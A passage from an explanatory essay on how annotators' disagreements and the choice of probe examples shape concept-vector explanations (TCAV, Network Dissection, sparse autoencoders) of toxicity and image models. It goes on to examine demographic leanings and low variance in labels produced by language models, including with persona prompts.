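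TCAV score = (zebra pictures with S(x) > 0) ÷ (all zebra pictures)

A score of 1 means that moving towards "striped" raises the model's "zebra" output for every zebra picture, and 0 means that it does so for none. Only the sign of S(x) counts, so a tiny positive effect on every picture gives the same score as a large one.

Human judgement enters through the choice of examples. Kim and colleagues ran some experiments with about 30 pictures from a search engine, and present the freedom to define any concept by example as an advantage. The examples can also introduce things the analyst did not intend. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a concept vector for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, perhaps because the CEOs in the example pictures wore suits.

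They also describe a significance test in which the analyst repeats the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time, and rejects the concept if the TCAV scores do not differ consistently from 0.5. This guards against meaningless vectors, but it cannot show whether other people would have chosen different examples of the concept, because those examples stay the same in every run.

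### Neurons and bottlenecks

Two other methods use human labels more directly. Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, names individual neurons. It starts from pictures in which people have marked objects, parts and textures. For each neuron, it finds the picture areas that activate it most, measures how much they overlap with the areas marked for each concept, and names the neuron after the best-matching concept. If annotators mark benches as chairs, a neuron that responds to benches may be named "chair".

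A concept bottleneck model first predicts scores for labelled concepts, such as "curved beak", and then uses those scores alone to predict a category, such as the species of a bird. Its concept scores should reproduce the annotators' judgements because it trains on them.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that this often fails. CUB, the standard test for concept bottleneck models, has 11,788 photographs of birds. A single crowdworker judged each photograph for 312 attributes. Later researchers kept 112 of these and gave every bird of a species the same labels, based on a majority vote across that species' photographs. If most photographs of a species show red males, the brown females are labelled red too. The voted labels match the crowdworkers' own for only about 82% of photograph-attribute pairs. Because only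 one worker judged each photograph, nobody can tell how much of the mismatch comes from the workers and how much from hidden body parts or differences between birds.

A classifier given only the crowdworkers' labels identified the bird species 37% of the time, while widely used concept models exceed 70%. Because the labels are noisy, this gap does not prove that the models use information beyond the labelled concepts. But Saralajew and colleagues also found that models trained on the voted labels predicted attributes of the bird's body, wings and tail from its head. A score named "wing pattern" may therefore track something that no annotator was looking at. As with crude toxicity classifiers, a model can be trained on people's labels without learning any of their concepts well.

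### How disagreement turns a concept vector

A hypothetical version of the news site's model shows how different kinds of disagreement affect a TCAV score. This model uses only two features of a comment, which are how hostile it is and how strongly its author writes in a certain dialect. The features are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

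Annotators in pool A call a comment toxic if its hostility score is above 0. Annotators in pool B read the dialect as partly toxic, so they call a comment toxic if its hostility score plus half its dialect score is above 0. The difference between the average toxic comment and the average non-toxic one points along (1, 0) for pool A and (1, 0.5) for pool B. These directions are 27 degrees apart. The pools disagree on the comments between their boundaries, which make up 27/180 of the total, or 15%.

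The site's model ranks comments by 0.3 × hostility − 1 × dialect, so its gradient is (0.3, −1) for every comment. A step along pool A's vector raises the ranking score by 0.3, so the TCAV score is 1. A step along pool B's vector changes the ranking score by 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the TCAV score is 0. The auditor would report that toxicity raises every comment's ranking score if they used pool A's labels, and lowers it if they used pool B's. Given enough examples, both results would pass the significance test.

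Both results are correct about the model, which rewards hostility slightly and penalises the dialect heavily, but each applies to only one annotator pool's concept of toxicity. The auditor would be wrong only to report either result as a finding about "toxicity" without saying which pool's concept it is based on.

Other kinds of disagreement are less harmful. Suppose pool A's annotators enter the wrong label at random 15% of the time. Half of the comments are toxic by their standard, so 85% of the comments labelled toxic really are, as are 15% of the others. The difference between the two averages becomes

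(0.85 − 0.15) × (toxic average − non-toxic average)

This vector is 70% as long as before but on average points in the same direction. Lowering the threshold does not change the vector's direction either. Annotators who share pool A's idea of toxicity but call a comment toxic whenever its hostility is above −0.38 would also disagree with pool A on 15% of comments. The table compares all these cases.

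| Labels from | Agreement with pool A | Angle from pool A's vector | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool A | 100% | 0° | 1 |
| Pool A with random mistakes | 85% | 0° | 1 |
| Annotators with a lower threshold | 85% | 0° | 1 |
| Pool B | 85% | 27° | 0 |

An explanation can therefore stay the same or reverse at the same agreement rate. The comparison also suggests a way to tell whether in-group annotators who flag more posts notice different things or only have a lower threshold, because a lower threshold alone would not change the vector's direction.

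### How large the effect is likely to be

The invented model was chosen to produce a reversal. If it had depended mainly on hostility, with a gradient of (1, −0.3), both pools would have given a TCAV score of 1. For a linear model whose gradient points in a random direction, turning the concept vector by 27 degrees changes the sign of the directional derivative 15% of the time. In a deep network, the gradient varies between inputs, so the TCAV score would usually shift partway instead of jumping from 1 to 0.

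How far real annotators would turn a vector can be estimated roughly from CREHate, the hate speech dataset from five countries. Random groups of annotators agreed on 81% of posts, and pairs of countries agreed on 78.8%. If the disagreement between random groups is due to chance, systematic disagreement between countries affects about 3.5% of posts. In the simple geometry above, this corresponds to a turn of about 6 degrees. For Singapore and South Africa, which agreed on 74% of posts, the turn would be about 20 degrees, though part of that comes from less consistent annotators in both countries. Real activations aren't neatly normally distributed, so these angles are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

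*From Stories to Features* (2026) helps interpret these angles. It built 1,036 concept vectors from stories. In one language model, Qwen3-8B, the vector for warmth versus coldness was about 19 degrees from the one for empathy versus indifference and 27 degrees from the one for emotional availability versus withdrawal. To check that such close neighbours were distinct, the study split each concept's stories in half and built a vector from each half. Neighbouring concepts were always further apart than the two halves of the same concept. A turn of 27 degrees would thus be like replacing one concept with a closely related one, while 6 degrees would be a shift within what most people would consider the same concept.

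The effect could be greater for a probe dataset about a single group. In the earlier example of 10,000 posts, Muslim and non-Muslim annotators disagreed only about the 200 posts on Muslims. When non-Muslims vote, those 200 make up 1.2% of the posts voted "toxic" and 2.8% of the rest. When Muslims vote, the two percentages are swapped. The part of the concept vector that represents "about Muslims" therefore changes sign, but it is so small that most TCAV scores would hardly change. If the auditor used only the 200 disputed posts, the disagreement would affect every example.

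### When the examples change too

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) provides the best-known evidence that explanations depend on the probe dataset, the labelled images used to produce them. The researchers used Network Dissection to name 123 neurons in a network that classifies scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields, first with ADE20K (19,733 images) and then with Pascal (10,103 images). The two datasets gave very different names to 60 of the neurons, including one that was labelled "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal.

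They also computed concept vectors from each dataset for 32 concepts that appear in both ADE20K and Pascal. The average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Each vector still separated examples well within its own dataset, with an average AUC of 0.92 for ADE20K and 0.88 for Pascal, so the low similarity was not due to the network failing to represent the concepts.

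These results do not isolate the effect of the annotators, because the pictures also differed. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20K's, and Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect such differences in content as a cause. The size of the gap also makes the annotators an unlikely explanation. A cosine of 0.08 is an angle of 85 degrees, and labels alone would produce it only if two groups of annotators disagreed on about 47% of the pictures. People rarely disagree that much about whether a room has a ceiling. Some of the name changes are also weaker evidence than they appear. One neuron's name changed from "tent" to "bus", but "tent" had an overlap score of 0.042, barely above the usual cut-off of 0.04.

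Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) show in *Explaining Explainability* how the choice of examples can mislead even when every label is correct. They trained networks on artificial images of coloured shapes. In one version of the images, only triangles could be red. TCAV scores suggested that the network trained on this version used redness to recognise striped triangles, but it probably did not, because it correctly classified all 2,374 images with striped triangles, whatever their colour. The concept vector for "red" also encoded "triangle", because red shapes in the network's training images were always triangles.

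Something similar can happen in the news site example. If hostility and dialect have a correlation of 0.5 in the auditor's comments, the average toxic comment will contain more dialect even when pool A, which ignores dialect, does the labelling. The difference between the averages then points along (1, 0.5), the same direction as pool B's earlier vector. The auditor cannot tell from a vector's direction whether its lean towards dialect comes from the annotators or the comments. A linear classifier with enough data could avoid the problem here, because hostility alone separates pool A's labels.

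A concept vector depends as much on the examples without the concept as on those with it. In a second experiment, Nicolson and colleagues used photographs that experts had labelled for clinical signs to examine a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. Random photographs as counterexamples produced poor concept vectors, so the researchers also tried photographs labelled as lacking the sign. Accuracy improved, but vectors for opposite signs, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were often most similar to each other, probably because they shared counterexamples. The researchers concluded that neither set of vectors could support a meaningful explanation. In toxicity data, annotators who overlook a veiled insult would put it among the counterexamples and so pull the toxicity vector away from veiled insults.

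The texts analysts choose for building a concept vector also affect what it captures. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) studied how language models represent mathematical structures. In an abelian group, the order in which two elements are combined doesn't matter. Texts about a well-known group that lacks this property still scored higher on the vector for "abelian group" than texts about the whole numbers, which have it. The vector had captured the texts' topic rather than which objects belong to the category. Vectors built from true and false statements about membership did much better. By the same logic, a vector built from articles about online abuse might respond more to discussions of toxicity than to toxic comments.

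Random variation is a separate problem, and easier to solve. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of a concept vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random counterexamples. TCAV scores do not always become steadier as N grows, because for some inputs S(x) is so close to zero that a tiny change in the vector flips its sign. They recommend averaging the scores from several runs.

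Their proof keeps the examples of the concept fixed, so the vector converges to a direction that depends on who chose those examples. In the invented case, more counterexamples would make pool A's and pool B's vectors more precise but leave them 27 degrees apart.

### Who labelled the probe datasets

Probe datasets are labelled by many different kinds of people, but often by very few people each. One person reportedly labelled all of ADE20K, which would make its concepts unusually consistent but also make it impossible to measure disagreement between annotators. The table lists other sources of examples.

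| Concept examples | Who judged them |
|---|---|
| Attributes of birds in CUB | One crowdworker per photograph |
| Clinical signs in skin photographs | Medical experts |
| Rulers and dark borders in the same photographs | Nicolson and colleagues |
| Positive and negative adjectives, for a classifier of film reviews | Wenkmann and Garreau, by hand |
| Some of the pictures in the first TCAV experiments | Kim and colleagues, with a search engine |

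Researchers chose or labelled the examples themselves in three of the five cases. This is reasonable for rulers, which almost everyone would recognise, but riskier for concepts where a research team's background might matter.

The most common probe dataset for images, Broden, combines ADE20K, Pascal and two other collections, and has labels for more than 1,190 concepts. Most are objects, parts, materials or textures that annotators from different countries would usually label alike. Colour is less clear-cut, because languages divide it differently. Russian, for example, has separate everyday words for light and dark blue, so a single vector for "blue" would cover two Russian concepts.

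CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, has a label for "attractive". A concept vector computed from that label separates faces its annotators found attractive from faces they did not. If an auditor uses the vector and finds that a hiring model favours attractive people, "attractive" means attractive to those annotators. A model could favour a different kind of face, which other people find attractive, and still pass the audit.

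### Auditing abuse classifiers with word lists

Researchers have also used TCAV to audit the toxicity classifiers discussed in earlier sections. In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) asked whether three classifiers treat negative emotion as enough to make a text abusive. A classifier that does will flag both "Muslims are disgusting" and "You have to stop calling Muslims disgusting".

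To define the concept, they inserted emotion words into short sentences about seven groups, including women, Muslims and immigrants. They took the words from the anger and disgust categories of the NRC Emotion Intensity Lexicon, which Saif Mohammad published in 2018, and kept those with an intensity of at least 0.5, which left fewer than 400.

To measure the size of the effect as well as its direction, they added up the positive values of S(x) and divided by the number of inputs. They then compared the results with a conventional test, which used 140 hateful and 140 non-hateful sentences containing negative words about a group. In the table's last column, 0 would mean that a classifier always tells these two kinds of sentence apart, and 0.5 would mean that it does no better than guessing.

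| Classifier's training data | TCAV score | Size of effect | Over-reliance in conventional test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Jigsaw | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| TweetEval | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The TCAV score alone does not distinguish Jigsaw from TweetEval. The size of the effect does, and it identifies the same classifier as the conventional test. For the news site's model, it would also have shown that a step along either pool's vector has a much smaller effect than dialect can have.

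The people who originally judged the words decided which ones define "negative emotion" in this audit. Someone who finds "bitter" mild and someone who finds it strong would put it on different sides of the 0.5 cut-off. Nejadgholi and colleagues built many concept vectors, each from 50 randomly chosen words, which gives some evidence of how much this matters. For TweetEval, every vector gave a TCAV score of 1, so the result does not depend on particular words. For Civil Comments, in a similar test with disgust words and no named group, the average score was 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.37, so a different list could easily have changed the answer. Random selection is still a weak test, since another culture's annotators might leave out a whole type of word.

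Some of the same researchers reported an earlier audit in *Towards Procedural Fairness* (Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues, 2022). It used a related list of 20,000 English words that annotators had scored for pleasantness. The researchers chose 100 adjectives for each of five levels, from very negative to very positive, and inserted them into "They are ...". For the label "toxicity", the average TCAV score was 0.87 with very negative adjectives, 0.47 with negative ones and 0 with the rest. Annotators who judged words less harshly would move some adjectives from "very negative" to "negative", which would change the measured effect of both categories.

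The researchers then replaced "they" with the names of identity groups. For some labels, the classifier became sensitive to neutral and even positive adjectives, which the researchers interpret as a sign of unfairness. Because every group is paired with the same adjectives, this comparison depends less on how strict the list's annotators were. But a word's meaning can depend on whom it describes. A classifier that flags "inspirational" as a description of disabled people might have learned to do so from annotators who recognised a real objection to the word. Scores for isolated words cannot capture this, no matter who provides them.

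### Whose reasons models match

Even people who agree on a label may have different reasons for it. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) tested whether explanations of models' decisions resemble some people's reasons more than others'. They recruited 744 annotators in six equal groups defined by age (younger or older) and ethnicity (Black, Latino or White). Each person labelled about ten texts and highlighted the words that supported each label. Two of the three datasets were about sentiment in reviews, and the third contained common-sense questions.

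To study annotators' reasons separately from their labels, the researchers kept only the items that all six groups labeled the same way, which left 152 to 209 per dataset. They then used two standard techniques to estimate which words most influenced each of 16 language models, and measured how much those words overlapped with each group's highlights. On the sentiment datasets, the overlap was greater for older annotators than for younger annotators of the same ethnicity in five of six comparisons, the exception being White annotators of film reviews. On the common-sense questions, the overlap did not differ greatly between groups.

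Jakobsen and colleagues conclude that models align best with older or White annotators, but the differences are small. Overlap with annotators' highlights averaged 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gap between the best and worst of the six groups averaged 0.054. Only one person from each group highlighted each item. If the overlap for a single item typically varies by 0.25 to 0.3, six groups with identical habits would show a gap of about 0.05 by chance on this many items. The agreement among 16 models adds little evidence, because the researchers compared them all with the same highlights. The age pattern is more convincing than the overall gap, but if age made no difference, at least five of six comparisons would still favour older people about 11% of the time.

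The study also concerns highlighted words rather than concept vectors, but it is relevant to them because people who agree on labels may have different reasons for choosing them. Two groups could label a probe dataset identically, and so produce identical concept vectors, even if their concepts differ in ways that don't affect how they label those texts.

### Concept vectors for different raters

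The closest work to a test of how annotators affect concept vectors comes from film recommendation. In *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems*, Göpfert, Haig and colleagues (2022) studied what users mean when they ask for something "funny" or "violent". They distinguish two kinds of subjectivity. In subjectivity of degree, people rank films in the same order but apply the word at different thresholds. In subjectivity of sense, they rank the films differently, as when "funny" means slapstick to one person and dry political satire to another. In the invented example, the lower threshold corresponds to subjectivity of degree and pool B to subjectivity of sense.

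The researchers used a dataset in which 100 raters compared films they had seen on 60 attributes. For each attribute, they first computed one concept vector for all raters. They then divided the raters into clusters, computed a vector for each cluster, moved each rater to the cluster whose vector best explained that person's answers, and repeated these steps until the clusters stopped improving. A single vector had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the judgements of raters left out of training. With about four vectors per attribute, the correlation rose to 0.67.

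This seems to show that raters use the same word in different senses, but some of the gain is probably an artefact. In a related test, Göpfert and colleagues assigned each new rater to whichever vector best fitted that rater's answers. If they did the same here, the score would rise even if everyone shared one sense, because each rater was matched to the best of several vectors.

Their other experiments indicate how large this artefact can be. Using user-supplied tags for films, they tried a meaningless label, whether a film came out in an odd-numbered year, and clustering raised accuracy on it by nine percentage points. The gain was two to six points for ordinary genres, such as comedy and horror, and 17 to 21 points for labels that the researchers had deliberately made ambiguous, for example by merging "zombies", "ghosts" and "vampires" into one. The improvement from 0.52 to 0.67 means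 that the vectors got about 83% of comparisons right instead of 76%. That seven-point gain is closer to the results for genres than to those for the ambiguous labels. The datasets differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that different senses account for less of the improvement than the correlations imply.

The clusters also contain no information about identity, since they reflect only how people answered. Each person rated only films they had seen, so someone who watches mostly horror and someone who watches mostly war films could have the same idea of "violent" and still produce different concept vectors.

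### An experiment that changes only the annotators

No published experiment seems to have changed only the annotators while keeping the model and the probe dataset's contents the same, although the literature on concept vectors is large and one may exist. The data for such an experiment already exist in the ratings that Goyal and colleagues published from their African American, LGBTQ and control annotator pools.

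Researchers could run the rated comments through an existing model and compute a "toxic" vector from each pool's labels. All three vectors would use the same activations, so any angle between them would come from the labels. Researchers could then shuffle the annotators into random groups, as in the test proposed for trained models, to see how large an angle arises by chance.

They could then calculate TCAV scores with each vector. A toxicity classifier would be a poor choice because all three vectors would probably raise its output and give scores near 1. The scores could differ more for a model less directly connected to toxicity, such as one that ranks comments or predicts which will get replies. The researchers should also separately analyse comments that mention identity, because the pools disagreed more about those.

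The overall angle between the pools' vectors would probably be small, because in this dataset the pools' odds of calling a comment toxic differed by at most 4%. But that average hides disagreements in opposite directions, which are the kind that change a vector's direction. It would be more surprising if the vectors for comments about identity were also nearly the same, because that would mean much of the disagreement over labels does not affect the explanation.

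### Finding concepts without labels

One reply is that researchers no longer need labelled examples to find concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by combining a few features at a time from a large collection. Nobody specifies the features in advance, so no annotator's concept can influence which ones it learns.

People still have to decide what the features mean. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) argue against assuming that such features match human concepts. They measure the match by comparing when a feature is active with when annotators say an attribute is present, so annotators' labels are still the standard for judging the features. If a sparse autoencoder found a pure "hostility" feature in the news site's model, the feature would match pool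 A's toxicity labels perfectly and pool B's only 85% of the time, so it would look more interpretable with pool A's labels. If a language model names the features instead, the question is whose judgement it reproduces.

Klotz and colleagues also used a test that depends less on labels. They created pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one, and checked whether the matching features switched on or off as expected. Autoencoders with more features tended to match the labels better but respond less reliably to these changes, so a good match with annotators' labels is not enough to show that a feature represents the attribute. Paired images work well for stripes because almost everyone can see what changed, but to make a pair of comments that differ only in toxicity, someone would first have to decide what toxicity is.

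Label-free methods do have an advantage when a disputed concept combines several simpler ones. If the autoencoder separated hostility from dialect, the auditor could report that the site's model rewards hostility slightly and penalises dialect heavily. Pools A and B could both accept that description, even if they never agreed on which comments were toxic. This depends on the autoencoder finding features that people can recognise, and Klotz and colleagues list several ways it can fail, such as splitting one concept across many features or merging concepts that usually occur together. If hostility and dialect often appeared together in the comments, the autoencoder might combine them into one feature, and the auditor would again need someone's labels to decide what to call it.

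## Labels made by language models

Many dataset creators now use language models in place of human annotators. The model receives a comment, a question and a list of answers, and its choice becomes the label. Supporters expect this to remove annotator bias, because a model applies the same instructions to every item and doesn't depend on the work for income. Critics think it will hide the bias, because a model reflects a viewpoint from its training and researchers can't survey its background as they can an annotator's. Both could be right, since a model can label consistently and still favour one group's judgement.

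### The case for model labels

One argument for model labels builds on the definition view. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared three leading models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) with three human annotators who had the same detailed definitions. The models were unanimous more often than the annotators in all three categories of harm, although unanimous models, like unanimous annotators, can all misread a definition in the same way. Some disagreements between the annotators and the models came from plain mistakes by the annotators, such as choosing one category when several applied. A model also applies a revised definition at once, whereas people need retraining.

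Another argument is statistical. Suppose 40% of women would call a comment toxic. One woman's label, read as an estimate of that share, is either 0% or 100%, so it misses by at least 40 points. A model that estimates the percentage directly only has to come closer. In general, if a share p of the group would say "toxic", the expected squared errors are:

average of k people's labels: p(1 − p) ÷ k

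one model estimate: bias² + variance

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, tested this on 120 comments, each labelled by at least 50 US crowdworkers from the group in question. For women's judgements, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels. That is useful but not precise, since with p at 40%, the average of four labels typically misses p by about 24 percentage points. Averaging more women's labels would reduce that error, but asking the model again hardly helps, because it makes nearly the same error each time.

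Amin and colleagues also found that, on chatbot safety ratings, a model's errors grew as the target group became more specific and were generally larger for less common groups. Most models were worse than people at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. Models therefore often work least well as substitutes for the groups that are hardest to recruit.

### How closely models match different groups

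In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) compared three models with individual annotators on four datasets of toxicity, offensiveness and politeness labels. Each model labelled every text with three prompts. The researchers compared men with everyone else, White annotators with everyone else, and people with and without a college education.

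Brown and colleagues report probabilities of agreement between 0.46 and 0.55, where 0.5 appears to mean no difference between groups. If so, the largest gap is like a model matching 60% of one group's labels and 65% of another's. Models agreed more with White annotators about offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-White annotators in one of the toxicity datasets. Disagreement among annotators predicted a model's agreement with them far better than any demographic trait did. Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern.

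Their categories could hide some differences, though. "Non-White" combines Black and Asian annotators, whose labels may differ from White annotators' in opposite directions. The term also covers different people in different datasets, since the toxicity dataset with the reversed result used volunteers from 87 countries and the offensiveness dataset used Americans.

*Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) compares models' ratings with those of separate demographic groups in five datasets with about 220,000 labels. The only consistent gap was that models' ratings correlated less with Black annotators' average ratings than with White annotators'. In POPQUORN, for example, GPT-4o mini's correlation was 0.42 for Black annotators and 0.67 for White annotators.

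Much of that gap may come from the number of raters. A POPQUORN comment has about seven White raters but usually only one or two Black raters, if any. An average of seven ratings is steadier than a single rating, so it correlates more strongly with any sensible set of labels. According to figures in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024), the comment accounts for about 29% of the variance in these ratings. The difference in the number of raters alone would then reduce a correlation of 0.67 to about 0.5.

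In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) compared 23 models' ratings of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy with those of different groups of annotators. They scored the similarity between the full distributions of ratings from 0 to 1. Models tuned to follow instructions, as chatbots are, scored 0.047 higher on average for White annotators than for Black annotators. Closing that gap would mean moving about 19% of a model's probability by one step on the five-point rating scale. When the researchers used equal numbers of annotators from each group, the order of the groups generally stayed the same but the gaps shrank. The models also matched college-educated annotators best, and men and women equally well.

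Labels made by language models therefore seem to lean slightly towards White, college-educated Americans. Switching to another company's model may not remove this lean. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), which studied judgements of what is legally reasonable, found small demographic leanings that were similar across model families.

### Errors that all groups share

These gaps between groups are often smaller than the errors a model makes for every group. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) compared eight models' ratings of POPQUORN comments with each group's average rating. GPT-5.2's estimates for offensiveness were off by 14 percentage points for people aged 18 to 34, 18 points for people aged 35 to 49, and 28 points for people over 50. Even the youngest group's error was as large as the difference between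 the youngest and oldest groups' errors.

In three more datasets, on irony, sarcasm and hate speech about Brexit, the one model tested, gpt-oss-120b, had roughly equal error rates across groups. None of 21 comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. Three of the six annotators of the Brexit tweets were Muslim immigrants in the UK. The model's labels differed from each annotator's 15% to 23% of the time, whichever group the annotator belonged to.

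Equal error rates do not prove that a model is neutral. Suppose it disagrees with each group on 20% of tweets. Every disagreement with the Muslim annotators could be hate that the model missed, while every disagreement with the others could be a false alarm. The model's threshold for calling a tweet hateful would then lie between the two groups' thresholds. Counting misses and false alarms separately would reveal this.

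Models can also be stricter about some subjects than others. *Rating the Raters* (2026) found that models' thresholds for hatefulness shifted significantly with the group a comment targets in 82 of 126 combinations of model and target. Human annotators can have such leanings too. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) studied TikTok comments labeled by five annotators. One of them applied the label "anti-immigrant" 40 percentage points more often than the others to comments about welfare and economic competition, but judged clear-cut comments much as the others did. The other four can outvote that annotator, but if one model writes every label, its leaning affects the whole dataset.

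### Asking a model to label as someone else

In persona prompting, dataset creators try to recover group differences by telling a model to label as a person of a given age, gender, ethnicity or country would. For the mosque comment, they might tell the model to answer as a 30-year-old Muslim woman from Britain.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested personas on sexism labels and found little benefit. With personas, GPT-4o's accuracy went from 76% to 75% in English and from 75% to 77% in Spanish, while one Llama model's accuracy fell from 64% to 58% in Spanish. Each language had fewer than 400 texts, so one percentage point is only three or four texts. The researchers also combined six answers per text into a majority vote, so these scores don't measure whether a persona's answers matched those of the group it named.

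Hu and Collier give a reason to expect little from assigning annotators' personas to language models. Models can use a persona when it is informative, but for most labelling tasks it isn't very informative. In ten datasets, everything known about the annotators, sometimes including their attitudes, explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance in labels. The same kind of information explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election. On survey questions where personal traits did predict answers, a large model given personas captured up to 81% of the variance that a regression fitted to people's real answers could explain.

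Personas can also introduce stereotypes. The table shows how far each group's actual offensiveness ratings were from the overall average in Occhipinti and colleagues' data, and how far the matching persona shifted instruction-tuned models' ratings. Ratings run from 0 to 1.

| Group | Real difference from the average | Shift caused by the persona |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
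| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

In POPQUORN, women rated the offensiveness of comments much as other annotators did, but models told to answer as a woman gave higher ratings. Telling models to answer as a Black person shifted their ratings in the right direction, but apparently too far. This overshoot is less certain because the dataset has only about 35 Black annotators. Still, the models' ratings were closer to those of Black annotators without a persona than with the Black persona.

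Giving a model a more detailed persona does not reliably improve its labels. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tested every combination of traits in five datasets with five small models. Among the personas, those with one to three traits usually worked best, and using the full set of traits made results worse. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no persona. On toxicity, four of the five did better with a persona, but that dataset has eight traits, which make 255 possible combinations. The best of 255 scores will tend to beat a single baseline score even if personas have no effect.

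### Whether 2026 models change this

Mehrotra and colleagues' results include several leading models from early 2026, which newer ones have since replaced. The table gives each model's average error, in percentage points, in estimating how different groups rated offensiveness.

| Model | No persona | Persona | A few labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 13.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4 | 14.3 | 5.0 |
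| GPT-5.2 | 18.7 | 18.4 | 13.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.7 | 41.4 | 6.0 |

Personas made almost no difference to two of these models and made the other two worse. A few examples of human labels improved three of the four, one of them enormously. The examples came from randomly chosen annotators, so a model could learn from them roughly what threshold people use when applying a label, but little about any one group. The improvement is therefore further evidence that most of the error was common to all groups.

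Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*. They treat a person's label as the sum of a general reaction to the text, a shift associated with the person's demographic traits, and a remainder specific to that person. Averaging n people's labels reduces the variance of the remainder to 1/n of its original size, which makes a small demographic shift easier to detect. Across nine models and three datasets, adding personas barely changed how accurately the models predicted individuals' labels (from 58.7% to 58.8%). But when the models also had to reason about how the person's background might matter, the correlation between predicted and real average labels for each text rose from 0.43 to 0.54.

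Part of that gain may not depend on the personas' content. A model without a persona may answer "not offensive" every time, giving an estimate of 0%. If personas make it answer "offensive" three times in ten, the estimate rises to 30%, which is often closer to the actual share of people offended, even if the wrong personas objected. A comparison with random personas would help test this. Personas also improved the models' direct estimates of how people in general would react, so averaging can't explain the whole gain. One annotator's identity should be irrelevant to those estimates, so the personas may have worked partly by making the models account for differences between people.

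### Why model labels vary less

Five annotators bring different backgrounds to a comment, but one language model given the same prompt five times calculates the same probabilities each time. If the dataset's creators always take the most probable answer, they get the same label five times. They can instead draw answers at random according to the probabilities, but one answer often has most of the probability, so most of the labels will still be the same.

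Occhipinti and colleagues measured how evenly models spread their probability over five possible ratings, from 0 (all on one rating) to 1 (equal). Models that had only learned to predict text averaged 0.919, and instruction-tuned models averaged 0.274. A score of 0.919 could correspond to probabilities of 38%, 25%, 17%, 12% and 8%, and 0.274 to 88%, 9%, 3%, 0% and 0%. Amin and colleagues found that further training after text prediction cut the variance of models' estimates about tenfold but generally increased their bias. This further training rewards preferred answers, which may be why one answer comes to dominate, but neither study isolates the cause.

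The effect is severe for a dataset meant to record disagreement. Suppose 40% of people would call the mosque comment toxic, but a model gives "toxic" a probability of 5%. Five random people would all answer "not toxic" about 8% of the time, while five random draws from the model would all be "not toxic" about 77% of the time. The dataset would then have a high agreement score and little record of the people who found the comment toxic.

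Making the model's answers more random would restore some variety, but not consistent disagreement. In the earlier example of ten annotators, two people dissented together on the same 20 posts, which suggested a shared reading. Independent random draws have no such pattern across posts, so they look like carelessness. Personas can produce a pattern, but it may be a stereotype. Mixing models from different companies adds some real variety, although Amin and colleagues found that it reduced errors only modestly. They also warn that a model whose estimates settle on a wrong value can reinforce a monoculture, and they recommend regular checks by people.

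### Concept examples and feature descriptions

Language models can also write the examples used to explain other models. An auditor who wants a concept vector for toxicity can ask a language model to write 100 toxic comments and 100 harmless ones. That model then influences the comments' language, whom they insult and how.

Suppose toxic comments come in two kinds, open insults and veiled sneers, and the audited network represents them as two directions at right angles. If people write equal numbers of each as examples, the vector from the harmless average to the toxic average points halfway between the two directions. If a language model writes the examples and 90% of the toxic ones are open insults, the vector turns about 39 degrees toward the open-insult direction, more than it turned in the earlier example of annotators who read a dialect as toxic. An audit with that vector could largely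 miss how the network treats veiled sneers like the comment about the mosque.

The 90% figure is invented, and the effect on an audit is inferred. The studies of group differences tested how models label existing texts, not which examples they write. In a study by Suvarna and colleagues, adding comments written by a language model changed which posts annotators found toxic, which is evidence that machine-written material affects people's judgements. But the study did not compare these comments with ones written by people of different cultures.

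If a language model also labels the examples, its threshold and topical leanings affect the labels. Researchers have measured those leanings directly, but their effect on a concept vector's direction is again an inference. The earlier calculations suggest that a different threshold would change that direction less than a different idea of what is toxic would.

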